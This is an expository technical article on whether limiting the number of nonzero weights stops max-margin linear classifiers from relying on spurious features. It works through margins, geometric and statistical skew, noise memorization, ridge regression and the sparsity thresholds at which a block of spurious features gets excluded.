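# Can sparsity keep a max-margin linear classifier from relying on spurious features?

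## Margins, sparse weights and spurious features

A spurious feature is a property of the data that correlates with the correct label during training but may stop doing so once the classifier is in use. The standard example is telling photographs of cows from photographs of camels, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents as a thought experiment. Most cows in the training photographs stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so a neural network can reach a low training error by relying on the color of the landscape. It then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) considers the extreme case, in which the backgrounds are swapped and every cow seen in use stands in a desert. Real collections of photographs can pose the same problem.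 The pictures in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) come from twenty camera traps, each fixed in one place, so the background hardly changes between pictures from the same camera.

Linear classifiers are the simplest setting for studying the problem, because each feature has a single weight and a weight of zero removes the feature. A natural proposal is to allow only a few nonzero weights, in the hope that they fall on features of the animal and not the background. Whether this works depends on how training chooses the weights, and much of the theory concerns the max-margin rule.

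### Scores and margins

Write an input as a list of numbers x, its features, and its label as y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A linear classifier has a list of weights w, one per feature, and computes the score w·x, the sum of every weight times its feature. The sign of the score is the predicted label, so the product y(w·x) is positive exactly when the prediction is right. (Many versions add a constant to the score. When the two classes mirror each other, it makes no essential difference.)

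Doubling all the weights doubles every score but changes no prediction, so scores are comparable only when the length of w is fixed. Length usually means the L2 norm ‖w‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The margin of a classifier is the smallest value of y(w·x) over the training points when ‖w‖₂ = 1. If every point is on its correct side, the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. The hard-margin classifier is the w with the largest margin, and it exists only for linearly separable data, where some w classifies every training point correctly.

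Most proofs use an equivalent form, which finds the w with the smallest norm among those satisfying y(w·x) ≥ 1 at every training point. The two forms agree because dividing a w of length 1 and margin γ by γ gives a vector that satisfies this constraint and has norm 1/γ, so a larger margin means a smaller norm. One can then compare the norms needed to separate the data with different sets of features.

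Real data are often not separable, so the ordinary support vector machine (SVM) uses a soft margin. Each training point gets a slack ξ ≥ 0, the amount by which its y(w·x) may fall short of 1, and training minimizes ½‖w‖₂² plus C times the sum of the slacks. A large C penalizes shortfalls heavily and brings the solution close to the hard margin.

The choice of norm affects how a max-margin classifier spreads its weight. Suppose two features are exact copies of each other, both always equal to y. With ‖w‖₂ = 1, putting all the weight on one of them gives a margin of 1, while putting 1/√2 on each gives √2, about 1.41. With n copies, the best margin is √n. Under the L1 norm ‖w‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute weights, spreading the weight doesn't increase the margin. With ‖w‖₁ = 1, any division of positive weight between the copies gives a margin of 1. "Max-margin" therefore means a different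 classifier for each norm. Spreading weight increases the margin under L2, which is also why the L2 classifier uses spurious features.

The L2 version matters in practice because ordinary training leads to it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weight vector toward the L2 max-margin direction whenever the data are linearly separable. This loss is the sum of log(1 + e^(−y(w·x))) over the training points and includes neither the norm nor the margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the effect as singling out one solution among infinitely many with no training errors. For almost all datasets, the remaining distance to the max-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t after t steps, so a classifier may still be some way off at the end of a realistic training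 run. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, instead leads to the L1 max-margin classifier if its steps are small enough.

Something similar seems to hold in neural networks, whose last layer is a linear classifier on features that the earlier layers learn. *Position* (2026) describes how this should show up in training. After the training error reaches zero, the margin on those features should keep growing and the last layer should turn toward a max-margin solution.

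### Invariant and spurious features

An invariant feature, which some papers call a "core feature", has the same relation to the label in training and in use. For the label "cow", the animal's shape is invariant and the grass behind it is not. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Nagarajan and colleagues define the invariant features as those used by the classifier with the smallest worst-case error over all the distributions that might come up, and call the rest spurious. Both definitions concern more than the training data, so the background would be a good clue if cows always stayed on grass.

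For a feature that takes the values +1 and −1, the agreement rate p is the probability that the feature has the same sign as the label. Here, a distribution shift is a change in the agreement rate of the spurious features. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct predictions on new examples with the training value of p, and out-of-distribution accuracy is the share after p has changed. Suppose 90 percent of the training animals stand on their usual background. A classifier that uses only the background is then right 90 percent of the time in distribution, but it is never right if the shift puts every animal on the other background.

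An environment is a source of data with its own agreement rate. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, cows stand in pastures in 80 percent of the pictures from one environment and in 90 percent from another, perhaps because the photographers worked in different countries. The difference suggests that the background is unreliable, but this information is lost when the pictures are pooled. Their method uses it by looking for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies the method to text, with environments that differ in the strength of the spurious correlation. A limit on the number of weights needs no environment labels. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) draws this contrast between its sparsity approach and the work on invariance.

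### Limits on the number of weights

A classifier is k-sparse when at most k of its weights are nonzero, and its support is the set of features with nonzero weight. The support vectors of an SVM, by contrast, are the training points on or inside the margin. An SVM usually depends on few training points but on all of the features, which is the starting point of *Direct Convex Relaxations of Sparse SVM* (Chan, Vasconcelos and Lanckriet, 2007). The k-sparse max-margin classifier has the largest margin among all w with ‖w‖₂ = 1 and at most k nonzero weights. Without the limit on nonzero weights, it is the unrestricted classifier.

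Finding the best k-sparse classifier requires choosing a support. With 101 features and k = 10, there are about 19 trillion supports of size 10. The sparsity limit also makes the problem non-convex, so an algorithm that improves step by step may not reach the best solution. The usual alternative is to restrict the L1 norm instead, which is convex. In *1-norm Support Vector Machines*, Zhu, Rosset and colleagues minimize the total slack plus a penalty proportional to ‖w‖₁. A large enough penalty sets some weights to exactly zero, whereas a penalty on the squared weights only shrinks them.

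Limiting the L1 norm is a looser constraint than limiting the number of nonzero weights. A vector with k nonzero weights always satisfies ‖w‖₁ ≤ √k‖w‖₂, but a vector with one large weight and many tiny ones can satisfy it too. Chan and colleagues base their relaxations on this inequality. In their 2007 tests on fifteen public datasets, the ordinary SVM used 98 percent of the features on average and the L1 version used 66 percent, with error rates about a third of a percentage point apart. A theorem about k-sparse classifiers does not necessarily apply to the L1 version, or vice versa.

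The L1 penalty is good at dropping noise. Zhu and colleagues simulated two classes that differ in two inputs, then added as many as eight noise inputs. The test error of the L2 version rose from 8 to 18 percent, while that of the L1 version rose only from 7.3 to 8.4 percent. This result is not evidence about spurious features, because they help predict the label in the training data and noise inputs do not. The training data are therefore enough to justify discarding a noise input, but the reason to discard a spurious feature lies in data that the classifier has not seen.

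Sparsity also depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. Aaronson and colleagues call a function, linear or not, k-sparse if it depends on at most k of its input features, and they note that rotating the axes can turn dependence on one coordinate into dependence on many. Such a rotation doesn't change the predictions of the unrestricted L2 classifier, but it may change those of a sparse one.

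In work on neural networks, "sparsity" can refer to weights or to activity. A linear classifier with few nonzero weights uses few input features, but a network with few nonzero weights can still use them all, because it can have a path from every pixel to the output, including background pixels. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, search a trained network for a subnetwork that relies less on spurious correlations, switching off the weights outside it. Sparse activity means that only a few of the network's units are nonzero on any given input. Since different inputs can activate different units, a classifier that takes those units as input may still put weight on all of them.

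### The shared data model

A small artificial dataset is enough to state the problem exactly. Nagarajan and colleagues describe it in an appendix, in a slightly more general form that lets each spurious feature have its own agreement rate, and Zhang and colleagues motivate their work on networks with a linear example of the same kind. Each data point has these parts:

- a label y, equal to +1 or −1;
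- one invariant feature, always equal to y;
- D spurious features, each equal to y with probability p and to −y otherwise, independently of one another once y is given.

In training, p lies between ½ and 1, but when the classifier is used, p can take any value. In the photographs, the invariant feature would be the animal's shape, and the spurious features would be many small details of the scene, such as the color of the ground or the quality of the light.

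Together the D spurious features form a spurious block. Each feature predicts the label only weakly, but a majority vote over a large block predicts it well. With D = 101 and p = 0.6, the vote is right about 98 percent of the time. If p falls to 0.4 in use, it is right about 2 percent of the time.

A 1-sparse classifier with all its weight on the invariant feature has a margin of 1 and makes no errors at any value of p, so the data are always separable. The question is whether the max-margin rule, limited to k nonzero weights, picks that classifier or one close to it. The model is favorable to sparsity because all the invariant information is in one feature, whereas the shape of a real cow is spread over thousands of pixels, and because that feature predicts the training labels better, on average, than any single spurious feature does.

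### Kinds of evidence

Proofs hold for every dataset that meets their assumptions, including sizes of D that would be impractical to simulate, but they don't show whether photographs or text meet those assumptions.

Simulations can test a training algorithm on a finite sample while the designer still knows which features are spurious, but the results may depend on details of the setup. In the cows-and-camels problem of *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), the background matches the animal in 95, 97 and 99 percent of cases in three environments, respectively, and the animal features are a hundredth the size of the background features. A classifier therefore needs to put a hundred times as much weight on the animal features to get the same score from them. The shared data model does not have this handicap.

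Image benchmarks usually add a spurious feature to real pictures. Nagarajan and colleagues split the MNIST handwritten digits into two classes of five digits and attached a two-valued feature that imitates a background color. The feature was positively correlated with the class in the training data and negatively correlated with it in the test data. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell as they strengthened the training correlation. Such a benchmark can show that an effect persists on real images, but an added color is simpler than most naturally occurring spurious features. A pruned network may also do better on such a benchmark for reasons other than using fewer features.

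Probes on learned features come closest to the way people now use linear classifiers. A researcher takes the outputs of one layer of a trained network as features and fits a sparse linear classifier to them. The researcher isn't told which features are invariant and has to infer it from how accuracy changes under a shift. A single learned feature may also mix shape and background, in which case no choice of which features get nonzero weight can separate the two.

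## Why an unrestricted max-margin classifier uses spurious features

In the shared data model, the invariant feature alone can separate the classes. The unrestricted classifier still puts most of its weight on a large spurious block, because the extra features make the margin several times larger. A single spurious feature can also receive weight, either because of where the training points lie or because training stops long before the weights reach the max-margin direction.

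### A large block of weak features

Nagarajan and colleagues prove the result for a block in an appendix. Write a for the weight on the invariant feature. Since ‖w‖₂ = 1, the weights on the block have norm √(1 − a²). Let m be the largest margin the block could achieve alone with weights of norm 1, and suppose that m is positive, so the block separates the training data without help. The invariant feature adds exactly a to y(w·x) at every training point. The best margin for a given a is therefore

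a + √(1 − a²) m.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = 1/√(1 + m²), and the margin is then √(1 + m²). The invariant feature's weight is never zero, but the norm of the block's weights is m times as large as that weight.

We can see how m depends on the size of the block by giving every spurious feature the weight 1/√D. The block then adds to y(w·x) the number of spurious features that agree with the label minus the number that disagree, all divided by √D. This quantity has mean (2p − 1)√D and standard deviation 2√(p(1 − p)), which doesn't depend on D. As D grows, the quantity becomes large and positive even for the worst training point.

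Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent terms strays from its average, makes this exact. With c = 2p − 1 and n training points, m is at least c√D/2 with probability 1 − δ once D ≥ 8 ln(n/δ)/c². (The paper prints a much weaker condition, apparently through a slip. For p = 0.7, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it would accept a block of six features. Some training points would then almost certainly have exactly opposite patterns of agreement, and no weights on the block could separate them.)

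For example, suppose D = 400, p = 0.7 and there are 1,000 training points (illustrative values, not the paper's). With equal weights, the block's contribution averages 8 with a standard deviation of 0.92, and the lowest of the 1,000 contributions is typically about 5. A better division of weight within the block can only raise m, so m is at least about 5 and a is at most about 0.2. The margin is therefore at least about 5.1, compared with 1 for the invariant feature alone.

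If p falls to 0.5 after training, the block contributes only noise, with a standard deviation of about 1. The invariant feature contributes a constant 0.2, so accuracy is at most about 58 percent. If the correlation flips, with p at 0.3, equal weights on the block contribute about −8 on average, and accuracy is close to zero. The exact max-margin weights are not quite equal, but their sum must be large and positive to give a training margin of 5, so the outcome is the same.

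The invariant feature may still have the largest single weight. If the weights in the block are equal, each spurious feature has a weight of about 0.05, a quarter of the invariant feature's 0.2. The spurious features do harm because there are 400 of them and their contributions add up.

Nagarajan and colleagues also tested a neural network on a block of spurious pixels. They paired each MNIST digit with a second channel in which each pixel was on with probability p for one class and 1 − p for the other. In the two training environments, p was 0.55 and 0.60. For the test they set p to 0, an extreme shift that makes every pixel in the second channel disagree with the label, and the network's accuracy fell to 0.

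*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) proves a more recent theorem about training data in which interventions have broken some shortcuts and missed others. The missed shortcuts still match the label in every training example, and some faulty examples contradict the invariant feature. The unique max-margin classifier then puts all its weight on the missed shortcuts, so its accuracy is 0 when they all flip. The proof uses the fact that the smallest margin can't exceed an average of margins. In a suitable average, the terms for the invariant feature and the broken shortcuts cancel, so only the missed shortcuts can increase the margin. A genuine example in which a missed shortcut disagrees with the label can restore some weight to the invariant feature.

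### A single spurious feature

Failure with a block is perhaps unsurprising, since the block predicts the training labels perfectly. The main theorems of Nagarajan and colleagues concern "easy-to-learn" tasks, which satisfy five conditions:

- The invariant features fully determine the label.
- The invariant features have the same distribution in every environment.
- Given the label, the spurious feature is independent of the invariant features.
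- There is one spurious feature, and in training it takes only the values −B and B.
- The invariant and spurious features are separate inputs, not mixtures.

Each condition excludes a simpler reason for failure. If the invariant feature is noisy, for example, the spurious feature adds information, so the most accurate classifier on the training distribution uses both. Such noise also limits what sparsity can achieve. The fourth condition excludes the block.

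An experiment on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, shows why the fifth condition matters. The researchers added a line to one color channel of every picture, regardless of class, and changed the line's brightness for the test. The accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of image network, fell by 27 percent or more. That channel also contained a faint copy of the object, so changing the line affected a network that used the channel to recognize the object. When the researchers removed the copy, changing the line did not reduce accuracy.

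The simplest easy-to-learn task is the shared data model with D = 1 and a spurious feature of size B. Its training points occupy only four positions, one for each combination of label and background. If the classifier's weights on the invariant and spurious features are w_inv and w_sp, a margin of at least 1 at every point requires both w_inv + B·w_sp ≥ 1 and w_inv − B·w_sp ≥ 1. Any spurious weight raises the margin for one group of points by exactly as much as it lowers the margin for the other, so the weights with the smallest norm are w_inv = 1 and w_sp = 0. This holds however strong the correlation is, as long as the training data contain at least one exception to it. The max-margin classifier therefore does not fail on the four-point version of cows and camels, although classifiers for real pictures do fail.

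Nagarajan and colleagues trace the difference to the norm needed to fit real invariant features. They represented MNIST digits with 50,000 random ReLU features, each a randomly weighted sum of the pixels with negative results set to zero. The norm of a max-margin classifier on these features grew with the number of digit images it had to fit, and the same was true for two classes of CIFAR10. They did not prove that the norm must grow, but guessed that it does because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples.

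The majority is the set of training points whose spurious feature agrees with the label, and the minority is the rest. Let ‖w_all‖ be the smallest norm that fits all the points with a margin of 1 using only invariant features, and let ‖w_min‖ be the smallest norm that fits just the minority in the same way. When the minority is small, ‖w_min‖ is much smaller than ‖w_all‖. Because of this gap, called the geometric skew, a classifier can fit all the points with a smaller norm if it uses the spurious feature for the majority and the invariant features only to correct the minority.

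Write r for ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and set B = 1. The informal version of their Theorem 1 bounds the spurious weight of the minimum-norm classifier by

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

The lower bound comes from pricing the shortcut. A spurious weight of 1 gives the majority a margin of 1. It contributes −1 on the minority, where the invariant part must therefore contribute 2, at a norm of 2‖w_min‖. The total norm is √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²), and the max-margin classifier can't need more than that. A classifier with a smaller spurious weight w_sp needs at least 1 − w_sp from its invariant features on every point, which costs at least (1 − w_sp)‖w_all‖. If w_sp is too small, this cost exceeds the price of the shortcut. (The correction for the minority must also leave the majority on the right side, but in the experiments this added little to the norm.)

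Suppose ‖w_min‖ = 10 and ‖w_all‖ = 50. The shortcut has a norm of about 20, so 50(1 − w_sp) ≤ 20 and the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the spurious feature of a majority point then lowers y(w·x) by at least 1.2, which is enough to put the points nearest the boundary on the wrong side. The theorem's formula gives only 0.1 for the same case because it was chosen for simplicity over tightness.

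The upper bound on the spurious weight comes from the minority points, where a positive w_sp reduces the margin. To keep a margin of 1 on those points, the invariant part must contribute at least 1 + w_sp, which requires a norm of at least (1 + w_sp)‖w_min‖. This limits w_sp because the norm of the whole classifier is at most ‖w_all‖. In the four-point dataset, ‖w_min‖ and ‖w_all‖ are equal, so r = 1 and the spurious weight is zero, which matches the direct calculation.

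### Evidence for the geometric skew

The theorem accounts for the failure on the two-class MNIST task, where accuracy fell further as the training correlation grew. A stronger correlation means a smaller minority, a smaller r and a larger spurious weight. The same researchers looked for the effect in ordinary data by training a linear classifier on an obesity dataset with 20 features, such as height, weight and habits. They sampled the training set so that use of public transport matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. That feature's share of the max-margin classifier's norm rose from 0.008 to 0.12. Accuracy was 99.5 percent on test cases where transport matched the label and 57.2 percent on the others.

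Their experiments with neural networks also supported this. In one, they drew colored lines on CIFAR10 pictures in ten configurations, one per class, and the configuration matched the class in half the training pictures. A ResNet lost at least about 10 percent of its accuracy when this correlation changed.

In another experiment, they tinted pictures of cats and dogs blue or green. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training pictures were greenish. When every test picture was greenish, accuracy fell by about 20 percent or more, even though the tint was independent of the label. Their explanation was that the sum of the two color channels is the same picture under either tint, but their difference is the picture times a positive number when it is bluish and times a negative number when it is greenish. A classifier that uses the difference therefore works on the bluish majority and fails on the greenish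 minority. The loss was smaller when a tenth of the training pictures were greenish.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, so the argument applies to networks only by analogy. Instead of a max-margin norm, the researchers measured how far the network's weights moved from their starting values, and that distance also tended to grow with the size of the training set.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, showed that whether group imbalance causes this kind of skew depends on the tails of the data distribution. In their model, each combination of label and background forms a cloud of points, and all the clouds have the same shape around different centers. Only the outermost points affect the max-margin boundary. The largest of n draws from a Gaussian grows like √(2 ln n), so a large majority cloud reaches closer to the boundary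 than a small minority cloud. If the difference in reach is more than about twice the size of the spurious feature, the max-margin direction approaches the one it would have with no minority. Uniformly distributed clouds have a hard edge that both groups reach, so the classifier approaches the invariant one instead.

If so, discarding majority examples until the groups are equal should help. Chaudhuri and colleagues measured each classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst. On Waterbirds, where most birds are pictured on a matching water or land background, retraining a network's last layer on balanced data raised this accuracy from 63 to 88 percent. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in portraits and hair color correlates with gender, it rose from 36 to 83 percent. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) suggested that on held-out data,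 whose features cluster less tightly than those of the training data, the max-margin bias could itself produce a classifier that ignores the spurious feature.

### Fitting the exceptions with noise

The classifier can also fit the minority with only a small increase in weight norm because the data contain many irrelevant features. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied inputs with one invariant feature equal to y, one spurious feature of size B, and d − 2 features of pure Gaussian noise. If k training examples break the spurious correlation, the classifier can point its noise weights toward those examples. The contribution of these weights to each of the k examples then grows in proportion to d, while their random effect on any other training point grows only like √d.

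By a rough calculation, raising y(w·x) by 2 at each exception takes noise weights with a norm of about 2√(k/d), whereas the invariant feature alone needs a weight of 1. When d is much larger than k and B is large, using the spurious feature and the noise together therefore takes a smaller weight norm. Puli and colleagues proved that in this regime the max-margin classifier depends more on the spurious feature than on the invariant one, and that its accuracy on new exceptions is at most 50 percent. The result holds even with fewer features than training points. In their simulation, a linear model with 300 features fitted all 1,000 training points but got fewer than 40 percent of test points right when the agreement rate fell from 0.9 in training to 0.1 in testing.

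They proposed training losses that push every point toward the same margin. With fewer features than training points, only the invariant feature can give exactly equal margins in their data. But Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that linear networks were still biased toward shortcut features even with the margin controlled. They concluded that the max-margin bias is not the only major cause of shortcut learning.

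Noise features matter more when a model is overparameterized, meaning that it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training point. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size on CelebA and Waterbirds, giving the smaller groups more weight in the loss. Larger models had lower average error but higher error on the worst group. On CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6 percent for the smallest network and over 60 percent for networks large enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6 percent for the best small model and 42.4 percent for the best overparameterized model.

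Their theory uses one noisy invariant feature, one much less noisy spurious feature and N noise features. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so a model can memorize one example without affecting the others. Each memorized example adds to the squared norm of the weights. A classifier based on the spurious feature has to memorize only the minority examples, but one based on the invariant feature has to memorize a constant fraction of all the examples. If the minority is small enough, the classifier based on the spurious feature has the lower norm. They proved that if the minority is at most one example in 2,001 and the noise meets further conditions, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds once N is large enough. With no noise features, a classifier trained on the reweighted loss can have a worst-group error below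 one quarter.

That imbalance is extreme, but in their simulations larger models did worse on the minority group even when it made up 10 percent of the data. The effect disappeared when they balanced the groups or removed the signal from the spurious features.

Giving minority examples more weight in the loss does not help a model that fits all the data, because the max-margin direction depends on the points' positions, not their weights. Removing majority examples, however, changes the direction. Sagawa and colleagues reduced the worst-group error of an overparameterized network to 15.1 percent using only 3.4 percent of the CelebA training data.

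### Training that stops early

Gradient descent can leave weight on a spurious feature even when the max-margin classifier puts none there. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to statistical skew, meaning that the majority group has more examples than the minority, regardless of where the points lie. At the start of training, all the points have roughly the same loss, so the first updates increase the spurious weight in proportion to (2p − 1)B. Later updates could remove this weight, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls.

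For the four-point dataset with B = 1 and the exponential loss e^(−y(w·x)), one can solve the training dynamics exactly in continuous time t, starting from zero weights:

w_inv + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt), and w_inv − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The spurious weight rises toward ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) while the invariant weight keeps growing like ln t, so the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight falls, but slowly. For p = 0.9, training a thousand times longer, from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000, only lowers the ratio from about 0.17 to 0.08.

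Their Theorem 2 extends this to every easy-to-learn task in which the invariant features have the same distribution in the majority and the minority, which rules out a geometric skew. The contribution of the spurious feature relative to that of the invariant features is at most of order ln(p/(1 − p))/ln t and at least of order ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))]/ln t. Both bounds are zero at p = ½ and grow with p. They sharpen the general 1/log t rate of Soudry and colleagues by showing how a stronger correlation slows convergence.

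The weight left on the spurious feature does not always cause errors. In the exact solution, w_inv is always larger than w_sp, so flipping the sign of the spurious feature never changes the prediction if its magnitude stays the same. A flip can change the prediction if the spurious feature is larger at test time than in training, or if some examples have weaker invariant features than others.

The researchers isolated the statistical skew by pairing every image in a set of MNIST digits with both values of a spurious feature, so the groups were equal in size and had identical positions. They then duplicated majority examples until the ratio was 10:1. Copies don't change the geometry, so a max-margin classifier would be the same for both datasets. But the network trained on the duplicated data was less robust than the one trained on the balanced data when the size and correlation of the spurious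 feature changed. A ResNet on CIFAR10 gave the same result. Even the network trained on balanced data was not fully robust there, which the researchers suspected had causes specific to neural networks.

The remedies for a statistical skew differ from those for a geometric skew. Sampling the minority more often removes a statistical skew, and an L2 penalty on the weights speeds up convergence to the max-margin direction, but neither changes that direction.

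Nonlinear models can also learn a spurious feature early. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs have different signs, which no linear classifier can detect, and a third input usually agrees with the label. The paper proves that a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent learns the third input first.

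### Ridge regularization in regression

A preference for a small L2 norm has a similar effect in regression, which has no margin. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression with a ridge penalty, λ times the squared L2 norm of the weights. Each input has d invariant and d spurious coordinates, and the label depends only on the invariant ones, plus noise. To measure reliance on the spurious part, Bombari and Mondelli replace the invariant part of an input with an unrelated one and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the spurious part.

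With no penalty (λ = 0) and more than 2d training points, the expected reliance on spurious features is zero, because ordinary least squares recovers the true weights apart from noise. Reliance rises with λ at first, then falls back toward zero when λ is very large. Under some conditions on the data and sample size, the λ with the lowest test error on data like the training data provably lies in the range where reliance is still rising, so someone who tunes λ on such data will choose a model with some spurious reliance.

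A two-feature example shows the mechanism. Let the invariant and spurious features have variance 1 and correlation α, and let the label equal the invariant feature. With unlimited data, the ridge weight on the spurious feature is αλ/((1 + λ)² − α²). This is zero at λ = 0 because the invariant feature already fits the label. When λ is positive, dividing the weight between two correlated features gives a smaller penalty than putting it all on one, just as maximizing the L2 margin spread weight over copies. As λ becomes very large, both weights shrink toward zero, but the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant one rises toward α. Classification depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so the drop in the spurious weight at large λ does little to help.

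Bombari and Mondelli also connect the penalty to overparameterization. Even without a penalty, a regression on very many random features makes nearly the same predictions as a linear regression with a positive ridge penalty. It can therefore rely on spurious features where plain least squares would not. But the effect of adding more regularization depends on the setting. Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger L2 penalty, combined with extra weight for minority groups, improved worst-group error in overparameterized classifiers.

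### One weight or many

Sparsity counters some of these causes of failure better than others. A block spreads the spurious signal over hundreds of small weights, so limiting the number of nonzero weights removes most of the block's advantage. In the easy-to-learn tasks, geometric and statistical skews put the spurious signal in a single weight, which almost any limit allows.

In the data of Puli and colleagues, the shortcut works only because hundreds of small noise weights correct the exceptions. If a sparsity limit leaves only the spurious and invariant features, the problem reduces to the four-point dataset, and the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. But in the setup of Sagawa and colleagues, the invariant feature is too noisy to separate the classes. If the limit leaves too few noise features for the classifier to memorize the remaining examples, the data are no longer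 separable, and no hard-margin classifier exists.

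## When a sparse max-margin classifier ignores a large spurious block

Zhang and colleagues stated a proposition about linear classifiers that supports using sparsity against a large spurious block. In their setting, as in the shared data model, all labels and features are binary, and the spurious feature has many dimensions and correlates with the label in training. The features can be recovered from the input, and the invariant features contain all the information about the label, an assumption known as realizability.

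The proposition compares a sparse classifier with a regular one on such data. Once the spurious feature has enough dimensions, the two perform about equally well in distribution, but the sparse one "has better margin and out-of-distribution performance", as Zhang and colleagues write on their poster.

The poster's "better margin" probably means the margin on shifted data, because the same line goes on to out-of-distribution performance. On shifted data, a classifier that uses only the invariant feature still has y(w·x) = 1 at every point, while the unrestricted classifier gets many points wrong. The claim is false for the ordinary L2 margin on the training data, because the unrestricted classifier has the largest such margin of all linear classifiers, including sparse ones. With 400 spurious features, p = 0.7 and 1,000 training points, its margin is at least about 5.1, compared with 1 for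 the invariant feature alone. The claim is true on the training data if the margin is measured with the L1 norm instead. The invariant feature's margin is then still 1, but the margin of a classifier with equal weights on the block drops from 5.1 to about 0.26.

Here the sparse classifier makes no errors, and the unrestricted one is right on almost every new example drawn with p = 0.7. Held-out data from the training distribution therefore can't show which of the two will fail after a shift.

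Zhang and colleagues concluded that "sparsity on proper places" helps a model generalize out of distribution. They pointed to earlier work on linear models by Peters and colleagues, whose method also uses only a subset of the features. But that method finds its subset by comparing environments, and a limit on the number of weights doesn't provide that information. The proposition is obvious if someone sets the weights on the spurious features to zero by hand. It is harder to tell whether the max-margin rule, given only the number k, would also set those weights to zero.

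### Why the invariant feature keeps its place

The shared data model is simple enough to answer this directly. (The derivations and numbers below are worked out from the model and do not come from Zhang and colleagues.)

If a classifier uses k spurious features and not the invariant one, we can replace one of its features, with weight v, by the invariant feature with weight |v|. The old feature contributed either |v| or −|v| to y(w·x), depending on the training point, and the new one contributes |v| at every point. The norm stays the same and y(w·x) doesn't decrease at any training point, so the margin can't fall. Therefore, at least one of the best k-sparse classifiers includes the invariant feature.

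That leaves k − 1 places. Suppose k − 1 particular spurious features fill them, and let m be the largest margin these features could achieve alone with weights of norm 1. With weight a on the invariant feature, the best margin is

a + √(1 − a²) m,

the same expression as for the unrestricted classifier, except that m now refers to k − 1 features and not to the whole block. If m is zero or negative, the expression is at most a, so the best choice is a = 1 and the spurious features get no weight. If m is positive, the best a is 1/√(1 + m²), which is less than 1, and they do get weight.

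But m is positive exactly when the k − 1 features separate the training data without help. Let K be the smallest number of spurious features that can do so. The k-sparse max-margin classifier then ignores the whole block if k ≤ K and uses part of it if k > K. At k = K there is a rival classifier made of K spurious features, but its margin is below 1. Leaving out any one of its features, with weight v, leaves too few to separate the data, so at some point the others contribute zero or less and the total is at most |v|. (The exception is K = 1, where a spurious feature happens to match the label at every training point. Nothing in the training data then distinguishes it from the invariant feature.)

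This argument requires the favored feature to match the label at every training point, but doesn't require it to be invariant. The argument would therefore also apply to a spurious feature that matches every training label.

### How large k can be

A simple vote gives an upper limit on K. If a vote among some group of spurious features has the right majority at every training point, that group separates the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a vote of s features fails at a given point with probability at most e^(−s(2p − 1)²/2). The expected number of failures among n points is therefore at most 1 once

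s = 2 ln n / (2p − 1)².

For p = 0.7 and n = 1,000, this is about 86 features. Hoeffding's inequality somewhat overstates the chance of failure here. The exact binomial probabilities imply that a vote of any 86 features chosen in advance separates all 1,000 points about 92 percent of the time. A limit of k = 87 or more is then too loose to exclude the block.

The formula gives these numbers of features for other sample sizes and agreement rates:

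| Training points | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 230 | 58 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 345 | 86 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 173 | 43 |

The limit on k grows only logarithmically with the number of data points, so going from a thousand points to a million just doubles it. A stronger spurious correlation lowers the limit quickly, because a smaller block of spurious features can then separate the data. If each feature is right 90 percent of the time, about 22 of them can separate 1,000 points.

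The true threshold is lower than the table suggests, because the max-margin rule can use the best features in the block and weight them unequally. For example, a block of 400 contains seven non-overlapping groups of 57 features. Each group has about a 46 percent chance of separating 1,000 points by a simple vote, so the chance that at least one does is almost 99 percent. Unequal weights and overlapping groups provide many more ways to separate the points.

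For small k, the sparse classifier is safe because some points have opposite patterns of agreement between the spurious features and the label. On any four spurious features, about 44 of the 1,000 points should have the first two agreeing with the label and the last two disagreeing, and about 44 others should have the reverse. Any weights that give a positive total on one pattern give a negative total on the other, so four spurious features can't separate the data.

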